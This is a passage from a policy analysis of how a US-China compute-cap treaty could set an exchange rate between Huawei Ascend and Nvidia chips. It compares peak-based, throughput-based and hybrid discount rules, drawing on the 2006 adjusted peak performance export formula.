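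The shortfall also applies only to Ascends, and China owns many Nvidia chips. Khan and colleagues write that Chinese models are overwhelmingly trained on American hardware. If China filled its quota in the running example with half H100s and half Ascends, it would deliver 83% of the American throughput instead of 67%, assuming that Chinese engineers run H100s as efficiently as American ones do.

### What the treaty is supposed to equalize

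"Equal compute" could mean equal hardware, with each side allowed the same peak performance and responsible for how well it uses its chips. This reading favours the peak rule. The Ascend side's lower output would not count as unfair, just as a naval treaty that sets equal tonnage doesn't compensate the country with less experienced crews.

Fairness could also mean that each side's chips do the same amount of useful work on the day the treaty takes effect. That definition favours a rule based on delivered throughput, which would allow 185,500 Ascends. The equality would last only as long as neither side's software improved relative to the other's.

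Or it could mean equal potential over the treaty's life, so that each side could do about the same work over all the years that the treaty is in force. The allowance would then depend on a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty lasts ten years and that both sides keep the same chips. The Ascends' MFU rises steadily from 30% to 45% over the first five years and stays there, while the H100s' MFU remains at 45%. Relative to the 100,000 H100s, the Ascends would then have:

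| | Peak rule (123,700 Ascends) | Delivered rule fixed at signing (185,500 Ascends) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Throughput at signing | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Throughput after five years | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Average throughput over ten years | 0.92 | 1.38 |

Neither rule gives equal average throughput, but the peak rule comes much closer. About 134,900 Ascends would match the H100s over the ten years. A shorter treaty would need a larger allowance, because the Ascends would run immature software for a larger share of its term. For a two-year treaty, the allowance would be about 168,700. If the software gap never narrowed, it would be 185,500 for a treaty of any length. The two governments would have opposite incentives when forecasting how fast Huawei's software will improve, and nobody could settle the disagreement in advance.

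The treaty's purpose should determine which of these meanings applies. If the worry is a race, in which the side with more computing power develops dangerous systems first, current output matters most. If the worry is that the treaty will collapse, each side would start from the chips it already holds, and the extra peak performance that a delivered-throughput limit allows the side with weaker software could become very important within a few years.

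The question would barely arise under some treaties, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, which limits total operations and gives no country a quota of chips. Under that draft's memory test, however, a developer could keep 16 H100s unmonitored but only ten 910Cs. At the MFUs in the running example, the H100s would deliver about 7,100 TFLOPS and the 910Cs about 2,300. That gap is larger than the one the peak rule produces, but it affects only small users.

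Many American analysts would reject the idea that a treaty should equalize anything. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, Forethought) argues that the United States has about nine times China's compute, so it can slow its AI research to reduce risk and still keep its lead. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio between 9 and 12 to one and criticizes current export rules for failing to protect that advantage.

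If both sides filled a peak-based cap, China would go from roughly a ninth of American compute to two-thirds of American throughput. A Chinese negotiator could still call two-thirds unfair compared with parity, but China does not have parity now. The exchange rate between Ascend and Nvidia chips would also matter only if the cap were low enough for China to reach. At Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents, filling a quota of ten million with Ascends would take about eleven years.

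### Where the software gap comes from

A peak-based rule is easier to call unfair if American export controls caused the shortfall in Ascend's delivered throughput, because the United States would then benefit from a handicap it imposed. If Huawei simply wrote poor software, the United States has little reason to make up the difference.

Much of the software gap seems to come from Huawei's late start and its own choices. According to Epoch AI, Huawei first released CANN in 2018, while much of Nvidia's advantage comes from years of work with leading AI companies. Nvidia's engineers learn what to fix from these companies' demanding jobs. Huawei's older Ascends used a programming model that was hard to work with and incompatible with software written for Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 950 adds support for the programming model CUDA is built on, and Huawei gave up scarce chip area to do it.

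Under a peak-based treaty, Huawei could add circuits that make its chips easier to program and keep the whole benefit, because such circuits can raise a chip's throughput without raising its score. Adding cache or improving the links between chips could have the same effect. Nvidia could make similar changes, but it probably has less to gain because its MFU is already higher.

The export controls mainly affect the hardware. Epoch AI blames them for Huawei's shortage of fast memory and its reliance on older manufacturing processes. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise attributes the weakness of Chinese chips to controls on manufacturing equipment and on the use of foreign factories. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai makes the broader charge that the Biden administration focused on controlling the "critical nodes" that frontier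 AI in China depends on.

Export controls could even improve Huawei's software. Epoch AI expects them to push more work onto Ascends, which would reveal bottlenecks and give Huawei the kind of feedback Nvidia gets. Khan and colleagues think leading Chinese developers will help improve Huawei's software "voluntarily or by force", whatever the United States does. But Epoch AI also observes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, and it calls Huawei's feedback loop nascent.

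China has a stronger case on memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR around slower memory because it could not get enough fast memory. A peak rule would still count it the same as a 950DT, which has faster memory. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei makes in 2026 will be 950PRs. Huawei intends the chip for reading prompts, where slow memory matters less, but a country that had to use it for everything would lose throughput because of the export controls.

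A treaty could in theory compensate only for the part of the gap that the controls caused. If they accounted for five of the 15 percentage points between the MFUs in the running example, the treaty body would treat the Ascends as if they ran at 40%, and China could own 139,100 of them, or 15,400 more than under the peak rule. But no one has published an estimate of how much of the gap the controls caused. The two causes also interact, since weaker chips need larger clusters, which are harder to program.

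China could avoid the software problem by filling its quota with Nvidia chips, if both governments allowed it. Khan and colleagues note that the H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, so 100,000 H200s would fill the quota and run on CUDA. AI Frontiers estimates that the export rule of January 2026 could allow up to two million H200 sales to China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that Washington still permitted some sales under licence in November.

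Both governments have limited China's access to Nvidia chips. Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, apparently to promote domestic alternatives, according to Khan and colleagues. McGuire thinks the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The United States could stop issuing licences at any time, and in November it restricted remote access to American chips (L.A. Times, *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026). If China could buy H200s but chose Ascends, the lower throughput would be partly its own decision. If the United States refused to sell H200s, American negotiators would find it hard to dismiss the complaint that a peak-based rule is unfair.

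### The case against compensating for weak software

Opponents of a delivered-throughput rule can accept that the Ascend side starts behind and still argue against compensating it with 61,800 extra Ascends, because it would keep those chips after its software improved. Khan and colleagues found that developers have used recent generations of chips to train frontier models for about four years. Ascend software can improve a great deal in far less time, so the Ascend side could keep the extra chips for years after its software handicap is gone.

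Regular retesting would remove the surplus, but it would also remove the reward for better software. If the Ascends' MFU rose to 40%, China would have to retire the surplus chips, and its engineers would have saved electricity but gained no capacity. Likewise, if Nvidia's engineers raised the H100's MFU from 45% to 55% under a cap of 44.5 million delivered TFLOPS, the American allowance would fall from 100,000 chips to about 81,800. Each side would do better to delay software improvements until after the test, or to hide them. Under a peak rule, a country that improves its software keeps the full gain.

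A rule based on delivered throughput also takes away an advantage that the other side worked to build. Nvidia spent years on CUDA, and its customers put further effort into learning to use it. Both help explain why an H100 reaches 45% in the example. The rule would count that investment against the United States and allow more chips to the country that had invested less.

It is also hard to explain why software should be the only disadvantage the treaty compensates for. According to McGuire, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithmic innovation, applications and electricity generation. All of these affect what a country can do with its chips. A better algorithm, for example, can reduce the operations needed to train a model, which has the same effect as a faster chip. If negotiators adjusted the quota for weak kernels, the American side could ask for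 an adjustment for China's abundant electricity, and the two sides would end up in a long argument about national strengths.

Weak software is also not a fixed trait of a country. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test that ran two inference programs on the same Nvidia rack, at about 35 tokens a second for each user. One produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and the other 9,228. An American operator who used the slower program would have "weaker software" by a factor of nearly five, which is larger than most gaps between Ascend and Nvidia chips. Few people would say that fairness entitles that operator to five times as many chips, because the operator could switch programs instead.

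The extra chips would also raise China's peak capacity by half, which defeats the purpose of a cap meant to limit what either side could do in the worst case.

### Replies, and the possibility of refusal

Defenders of a delivered rule can answer that a peak rule would certainly and immediately disadvantage China, while the surplus is a prediction that might fail because Huawei's software might not catch up. Epoch AI says CANN remains years behind CUDA. Nvidia's software is improving too, and each new chip or model architecture can reopen the gap. If the Ascends stayed at 30% for the whole treaty, a peak rule would hold China to two-thirds of American output to prevent a surplus that would never have appeared.

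They can also question the claim that the United States has earned its advantage through investment. A cap already stops a country from using hardware it could afford. A cap of 100,000 H100s would idle nearly all of an industry in which American companies have invested heavily, and it would be odd to protect the return on software while giving up the return on chips. This seems a good reply to the claim about investment, but it doesn't address the practical point that a rule which cancels every gain will discourage both sides from reporting gains.

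Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, 61,800 extra Ascends would cost about $1.2 billion, before buildings and electricity. A Chinese company would usually prefer better software to more chips, so it would still have some incentive to improve its software under a rule based on delivered throughput, though a government that expects the treaty to fail might still want the extra chips.

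The most practical reply is that a treaty needs the consent of both governments, and China may refuse one that locks in its disadvantage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the premise that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States must therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. The same premise applies to chip quotas.

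Under a peak rule, China can overcome its disadvantage by writing better software, whereas a quota based on current stocks would lock in the nine-to-one ratio. But the shortfall would be visible on the first day, and Chinese negotiators would have to trust that their software will improve. They might also suspect that the United States would tighten its controls after signing and prevent the improvement.

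Either side can threaten to refuse the treaty. Without one, the United States keeps a lead of about nine to one, so it gives up far more than China does under any equal cap. Adding 61,800 Ascends to China's quota would make the treaty easier for China to sign but harder for the United States to ratify. Refusal is also weak evidence that a treaty is unfair, since a country can reject a fair treaty because it expects to do better without one. But because either side can refuse, negotiators cannot settle the exchange rate by proving that one side's complaint is unjustified.

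### What analysts and governments imply by their practice

American researchers usually compare the United States and China by peak performance, as Epoch AI does with its H100-equivalents. McGuire multiplies each chip's TPP by the number produced and calls the total the best single measure of a country's AI hardware production. By TPP, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025, and he expected them to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Khan and colleagues mostly use peak FP8, and put the H200 about 32% above the 910C.

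None of them presents these measures as a treaty rule. They use the measures to show that Huawei is behind. Epoch AI and Khan and colleagues both write that the gap is probably wider in practice than on paper because of Huawei's software. A measure that overstates Huawei's performance therefore makes their conclusion safer. In a treaty, the same overstatement would reduce the number of chips China is allowed, because each Ascend would count for more.

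Khan and colleagues also argue that performance per chip has limited strategic relevance because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by networking more of them, so performance per dollar matters more. That argument works in a debate about exports, but a cap on the number of chips would block this way of catching up. The exchange rate would therefore matter much more in a treaty than in the market.

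McGuire comes closest to using a delivered figure, but he states it inconsistently, which shows how easy such figures are to get wrong. He writes in one place that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, which means 1.67 Ascends per H100, and in another that the H100 is 60% better than the 910C, which means 1.6. For 100,000 H100s, the difference is about 6,700 Ascends.

Researchers who write about verifying agreements also tend to use peak figures, as Scher and colleagues do with TPP, but they do not discuss fairness. Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming processors with 33 H100s, apparently based on Nvidia's specifications. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists total operations, operations per second and TPP as possible units for a threshold, but does not choose among them and sets aside disputes over sovereignty. Inspectors can reasonably leave these questions to others, but a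 unit could then become customary before anyone has debated which side it favours.

Other American commentators doubt that there should be a cap. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, rejects counting and capping AI like weapons and thinks China would benefit if everyone else slowed down (NIPP, 2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead, which would remove much of the need for an exchange rate.

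Chinese officials and state media have so far objected to the politics of a slowdown and have said nothing specific about how to count chips. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry rejected the essay. The state newspaper China Daily wrote that the aim was "to blunt China's AI advance", according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* in Tom's Hardware. In the state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who described both American positions, for a slowdown and against a moratorium, as attempts to contain China.

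These statements suggest that Beijing would judge an exchange rate by whether it preserved the American lead, and would be suspicious of a rule that gave China two-thirds of American training throughput. Beijing might also link the rate to the export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics expect China to use AI talks as a cover for objecting to those controls. Under a peak rule, the objection would have some merit, because the controls affect how much work China gets from each unit of its quota.

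China would find it awkward to make the fairness argument openly, because it would have to say that Ascends reach a smaller share of their peak than Nvidia's chips do. Huawei's CloudMatrix paper claimed the opposite for inference. If that comparison were accurate, equal peaks would give the Ascend side more inference throughput, and the Americans would have grounds to complain.

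## Rules that combine peak and delivered figures

A peak rule gives the Ascend side in the running example two-thirds of the other side's throughput, while a delivered rule lets owners understate what their chips do. A treaty could instead multiply each chip's peak performance, which inspectors can verify, by an agreed factor for the share of peak that its type reaches in use. The United States and its partners adopted a formula of this kind for computer exports in 2006, and AMD (2026) still publishes the resulting scores for its server processors.

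### Adjusted peak performance

From August 1991 to April 2006, the US government scored computers for export licensing with a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very fast at for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific capability of computers using those processors by up to a factor of two. CTP also tended to undervalue vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, though officials considered them more important for national security.

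The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinated their export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The United States put it into effect on 24 April 2006. Adjusted peak performance (APP) adds up a weighted peak for every processor in a computer:

APP = sum of (weight × peak rate in 64-bit arithmetic)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other processor, and the result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT).

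The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) includes worked examples. The Cray X1E's vector processor did 16 operations per cycle at 1.13 GHz, a peak of about 18.1 billion operations a second, and scored 0.0163 WT. AMD's Opteron, an ordinary server processor, did two per cycle at 2.6 GHz, a peak of 5.2 billion, and scored 0.00156 WT. One Cray processor therefore equalled 3.5 Opterons by peak and 10.4 by APP. Exports to countries such as China needed a licence above 0.75 WT, so a Chinese buyer could get a machine with up to 46 of the Cray processors or 480 Opterons without a licence.

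The weights were rough estimates of efficiency. Officials chose 0.9 after analysing military and scientific applications and results on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of equations. They called 0.3 "a rough approximation" of how non-vector machines performed relative to vector machines over a representative range of applications. These explanations don't quite match, since the guide describes 0.9 as a share of a machine's own peak and 0.3 as a comparison between two kinds of machine. The inconsistency hardly mattered to buyers because officials set the licensing threshold in the same units, so only the three-to-one ratio between the weights affected how the two kinds of machine compared.

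### Why officials did not measure speed

Officials had considered a proposal to base the thresholds on the Linpack benchmark, according to *Export Controls*, a December 2000 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. A technical advisory committee had objected that the result would change with the operating system, so an exporter could not know a computer's score without knowing which operating system the buyer would install. Industry representatives said that companies would never agree on a benchmark and that designers would find ways around any that the government chose.

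Before CTP took effect, Gordon Bell, then chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, complained in *If you like pointless exercises* that no machine could ever deliver the speed that CTP implied. He wanted the government to use one or two benchmarks instead, chosen to suit whatever it was trying to control, such as weapons calculations or codebreaking.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a rating that was a single number, easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. It acknowledged that compilers and tuning could double an application's performance, but thought that no simple metric could capture this without benchmarking. In doubtful cases, it chose the higher score. If a processor had several modes, the exporter had to use the one with the highest score, and if the manufacturer claimed in a brochure that circuits could work simultaneously, the calculation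 assumed that they did. Exporters wanted low scores, as chip owners would under a treaty, and these rules left them less room to understate performance.

Many critics doubted that any speed score could work. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), cites a think tank's conclusion that neither MTOPS "nor any other parameter" adequately measured a system's performance. It also describes critics who thought switching to teraflops would merely replace one measure of relative speed with another. According to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001), a Pentagon report had already called the MTOPS controls easy to circumvent. The Pentagon report argued that a computer's power lies in its software and recommended protecting the software used for national security.

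GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) later criticized the threshold, reporting that officials could not document how they had arrived at 0.75 WT. At that threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that the government had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that APP scores were consistent with its own benchmark data for comparable systems, but it didn't tell GAO how many systems it had compared. GAO did not assess whether APP was the best replacement for MTOPS, and none of these critics examined the weights of 0.9 and 0.3.

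### How far the precedent carries

APP shows that governments can agree to discount one kind of machine's peak by a round number and apply that discount for years without running a test. But its weights depended on the hardware. To count as a vector processor, a processor needed at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers (small stores on the chip that each hold 64 or more numbers), both of which an inspector could check. An inspector can't tell from an Ascend chip how good Huawei's software is, and that software can improve by half within a year.

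China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it had no say in the weights that governed what it could buy. In a compute treaty, China would have to agree to every weight.

Some of APP's details would also not suit a treaty. It gives a chip without 64-bit arithmetic a score of zero, however fast the chip is at AI work, so a treaty would have to use FP16 or TPP instead. It rates a cluster on a standard network by its fastest server alone. In the guide's example, a cluster of Opteron servers scores 0.00624 WT no matter how many servers it has. A treaty that copied this rule would count only a small fraction of the computing power in most AI clusters.

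Officials raised the threshold as machines got faster, and it stood at 70 WT by April 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024). A treaty meant to limit computing power could not keep raising its cap, so an error in a discount would matter for longer.

### Four formulas

In a combined rule, the treaty could count each H100 at its full peak and each Ascend at a fraction of its peak, which this section calls its rating. For a cap of 100,000 H100s:

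Ascends allowed = 98.95 million TFLOPS ÷ (800 TFLOPS × rating)

A rating of 1 gives 123,700 Ascends, the same as the peak rule. A rating of two-thirds (a one-third discount) gives 185,500. Three of the four designs differ only in how they set the rating, and the fourth uses two exchange rates.

| Design | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fixed discount | rating = 1 − d, where d is the discount agreed at signing |
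| Scheduled discount | rating = 1 − d × (1 − t ÷ T), where t is the years since signing and T is when the discount reaches zero |
| Ratchet | rating = the higher of the previous rating and the latest test result, where the test result is Ascend MFU ÷ H100 MFU |
| Separate rates | Ascends allowed = H100s for training × training rate + H100s for inference × inference rate |

### Three years of the running example

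Suppose that all tests are honest and that the Ascend 910C's MFU is 30% in the first year of the treaty, 35% in the second and 40% in the third, while the H100's stays at 45%. The discount at signing is one third, matching the gap between 30% and 45%. Under the scheduled design, it falls to one sixth in the second year and zero in the third. The ratchet uses tests at signing and at the start of the third year, and the delivered rule uses a new test every year to set the allowance.

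With separate rates, suppose half the H100s train models and half serve users. The training rate is 1.86 Ascends per H100, based on the MFUs at signing. The inference rate is 1.67, based on the press report that a 910C delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance, and that percentage stays the same for all three years. The allowance is 50,000 × 1.86 + 50,000 × 1.67, or about 176,100 Ascends.

Each cell gives the number of Ascends allowed, then the work they deliver as a multiple of the H100s' work. The last column compares the Ascends' total peak in the third year with the H100s'.

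| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total peak, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 123,700; 0.67 | 123,700; 0.78 | 123,700; 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Delivered, tested every year | 185,500; 1.00 | 159,000; 1.00 | 139,100; 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Fixed discount | 185,500; 1.00 | 185,500; 1.17 | 185,500; 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Scheduled discount | 185,500; 1.00 | 148,400; 0.93 | 123,700; 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Ratchet, tested every two years | 185,500; 1.00 | 185,500; 1.17 | 139,100; 1.00 | 1.13 |
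| Separate rates, fixed at signing | 176,100; 1.00 | 176,100; 1.08 | 176,100; 1.17 | 1.42 |

The fixed discount gives the same result as a delivered rule with no retests. With yearly tests, the ratchet's row would match the delivered rule's, because the ban on lowering ratings has no effect when honestly measured MFU only rises.

Over the three years, the Ascends do 78% of the H100s' work under the peak rule, 94% under the scheduled discount and 117% under the fixed discount. The scheduled discount comes fairly close to equal work and ends with equal peaks, but only because the schedule roughly matches the assumed improvement in Ascend MFU. If Ascend MFU stayed at 30%, the Ascends would do 80% of the H100s' work in the second year and 67% in the third under the scheduled discount, while the fixed discount would keep the work equal.

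### The fixed discount

Once the parties agree on a fixed discount, it requires no more inspection than a peak rule. Deciding which chips qualify is harder, because the treaty would have to list them by model and each new chip would reopen the negotiation. DeepSeek's figures suggest that the newer 950DT does more inference per unit of peak performance than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so giving it the 910C's discount would enlarge that advantage.

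China would have an incentive to understate its MFU mainly before signing. If it demonstrated an MFU of 20% and the negotiators accepted that figure, the rating would be 0.44 and China could own 278,300 Ascends for as long as the treaty lasted. After signing, it would gain nothing by hiding good software, just as under a peak rule.

Near one third, each percentage point of discount changes the number of Ascends allowed by about 2,800, and a discount of a quarter would allow 20,600 fewer than a discount of a third. A test cannot settle a dispute over the discount, because a low result is only a lower bound on what the chip can deliver. The outcome would therefore depend on what the treaty said about a deadlock. If no discount applied until both sides agreed on one, the peak rule would stay in force and the United States could wait, whereas a provisional discount of a third would let China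 wait.

The treaty could send the dispute to a panel that must choose one side's final offer. This would encourage each side to make an offer the panel might find reasonable, whereas a panel that split the difference would reward extreme claims.

### The scheduled discount

Inspectors would have more work under a scheduled discount, because the allowance falls. In the example, they would have to confirm that China had retired 37,100 Ascends after the first year and another 24,700 after the second, and that nobody had moved them to an undeclared site. China might not buy chips that it could use for only a year or two, and then most of the early discount would go unused.

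The treaty could let the United States catch up so that China would not have to scrap chips. China would keep its 185,500 Ascends, and the American allowance would rise from 100,000 H100s to 150,000 by the third year, which would make the two sides equal in peak capacity. But both would then have 50% more peak capacity than the original cap allowed.

China would gain less from a false test at signing than under a fixed discount. If it demonstrated 20%, it could own 278,300 Ascends in the first year, 171,300 in the second and 123,700 in the third. Its Ascends would do 1.5 times the H100s' work in the first year, 1.08 times in the second and 0.89 times in the third, and the third-year figure is the same as if it had tested honestly. As with the fixed discount, no later test would give China a reason to hide improvements. But the false result would do its damage in the first year, which could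 be enough to decide a race.

Bell suggested something similar for the old export controls. He wanted the government to state its objectives and ask computer suppliers to propose a metric that would change over time. Treaty parties would have to negotiate the schedule themselves, but they could trade the size of the discount against the date it ends. In the example, the schedule gives China about 86,600 more chip-years over three years than the peak rule does. A fixed 19% discount over the same period would give it the same number. A side that couldn't accept a large opening discount might accept a smaller one that lasted longer.

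The parties could still disagree after signing if the forecast proved wrong. If Huawei's software stalled, China would ask for an extension, and the United States could let the schedule run. If the software improved faster than forecast, the United States would want to end the discount sooner, and China could refuse. Both sides would bear the risk of a wrong forecast, but neither could change the outcome by manipulating a test.

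### The ratchet

A ratchet treats each test as a lower bound, so the rating rises after a better result and never falls. Of the three designs with a single rating, it would require the most work from inspectors. Every round of testing would need reference workloads, sampled chips and time on large clusters, and the treaty body would then have to supervise the removal of any surplus Ascends. In the example, China would have to retire 46,400 Ascends after the test at the start of the third year.

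A ratchet, which bans lowering a chip's rating, prevents a country from showing an MFU of 30% at signing and 20% two years later to be allowed more chips. It does not help if the country shows 20% every time. China could then own 278,300 Ascends throughout, and as their software improved, their output would rise from 1.5 to two times that of the H100s. The ratchet also strengthens the incentive to hide good results, because a single one reduces the allowance permanently. If inspectors found logs in the second year that proved an MFU of 35%, the allowance would drop from 278,300 to 159,000 and China would have to retire 119,300 chips. That penalty might deter understatement if inspectors were likely to find such logs, but otherwise it would mainly encourage Huawei to stop publishing good results.

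The ratchet can also be unfair to an honest owner. Throughput often falls when developers adopt a new kind of model. For example, the SLAI T-Rex team's starting recipe for DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 11.67%. Suppose the Ascend's rating corresponds to an MFU of 40%, and a new reference model runs at 25% on Ascends and still at 45% on H100s. China's 139,100 Ascends would then do 62% as much work on that model as the H100s. The treaty body could limit the problem by comparing ratings only on models that both sides have had time to tune, but developers may be about to abandon those models.

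An error that rated the Ascend too high would be just as permanent. If American engineers reached a high MFU with a shortcut that reduced the quality of the trained model, and the treaty body missed it, China would lose chips. The treaty would need a way to annul a faulty result, even though it otherwise forbids lowering a rating.

If the parties disagree about whether a test was valid, the previous rating stays in force. That favours the side whose software is improving, so China would have reason to dispute every test that raised the Ascend's rating. The treaty could instead raise the rating on a schedule whenever a test did not take place. China would then have nothing to gain from delay, but the parties would again have to negotiate a forecast.

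### Separate rates for training and inference

If training and inference have separate rates, inspectors have to know which one each chip is used for. This matters less in the running example, where the two rates are close together. But in the earlier illustration, one B300 equals nine Ascend 950DTs in frontier training and three in inference. If the treaty allowed the equivalent of 50,000 B300s for each purpose, China could own 450,000 Ascends for training and 150,000 for inference. Training on all 600,000 would give it a third more training throughput than the treaty allowed. Using them all for inference would give it four times the allowed inference throughput.

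Inspectors could try to separate the uses physically by keeping inference chips in small groups with no fast links between them, which would rule out large pretraining runs. But the groups could not be very small, because DeepSeek spreads the experts of V4.1 Flash over 64 cards. Chips in separate groups could still generate training data for post-training.

An owner could understate throughput in either or both tests, and could also gain by misreporting use. In the B300 example, every B300's worth of capacity that China declares as training entitles it to nine Ascends instead of three. China would therefore want to call as much of its work training as possible, even if its tests were honest. A treaty that fixed the split between the two uses would remove this incentive but prevent both countries from adjusting to new ways of building models.

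A version of this design needs no throughput test at all. Peak arithmetic could set the training rate, and memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip writes answers, could set the inference rate:

training rate = 989.5 ÷ 800 TFLOPS = 1.24 Ascend 910Cs per H100

inference rate = 3.35 ÷ 3.2 TB/s = 1.05 Ascend 910Cs per H100

GAO mentioned in 2000 that defence officials were discussing controls based partly on memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2006 that the alternatives to CTP, which included formulas with memory or interconnect bandwidth, were hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. That objection is weaker now that the January 2026 rule on chip exports to China has laboratories check both TPP and memory bandwidth.

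The second figure distinguishes chips that a peak rule treats as equal. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the H200 the same FP16 peak as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, so an H200 would count as one H100 for training and 1.43 for inference. The same method would also distinguish the Ascend 950PR from the 950DT.

Inspectors could verify both rates from hardware, and neither side could change them by running slow software. But the hardware-only version doesn't help the side with weaker software. If the H100s were split equally between the two uses, it would allow China about 114,200 Ascend 910Cs. That is fewer than the 123,700 allowed under the peak rule, because the 910C's bandwidth is closer to the H100's than its arithmetic speed is.

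The parties would also have more to disagree about than under a single discount, since they would have to settle two rates and the boundary between the uses. Post-training is the obvious dispute because it resembles both uses. In the earlier illustration, it took 4.5 Ascends to match one B300 in post-training. If the treaty counted post-training as training, China would get twice as many Ascends as it needed to match the B300s at that work, and if the treaty counted it as inference, China would get a third too few.
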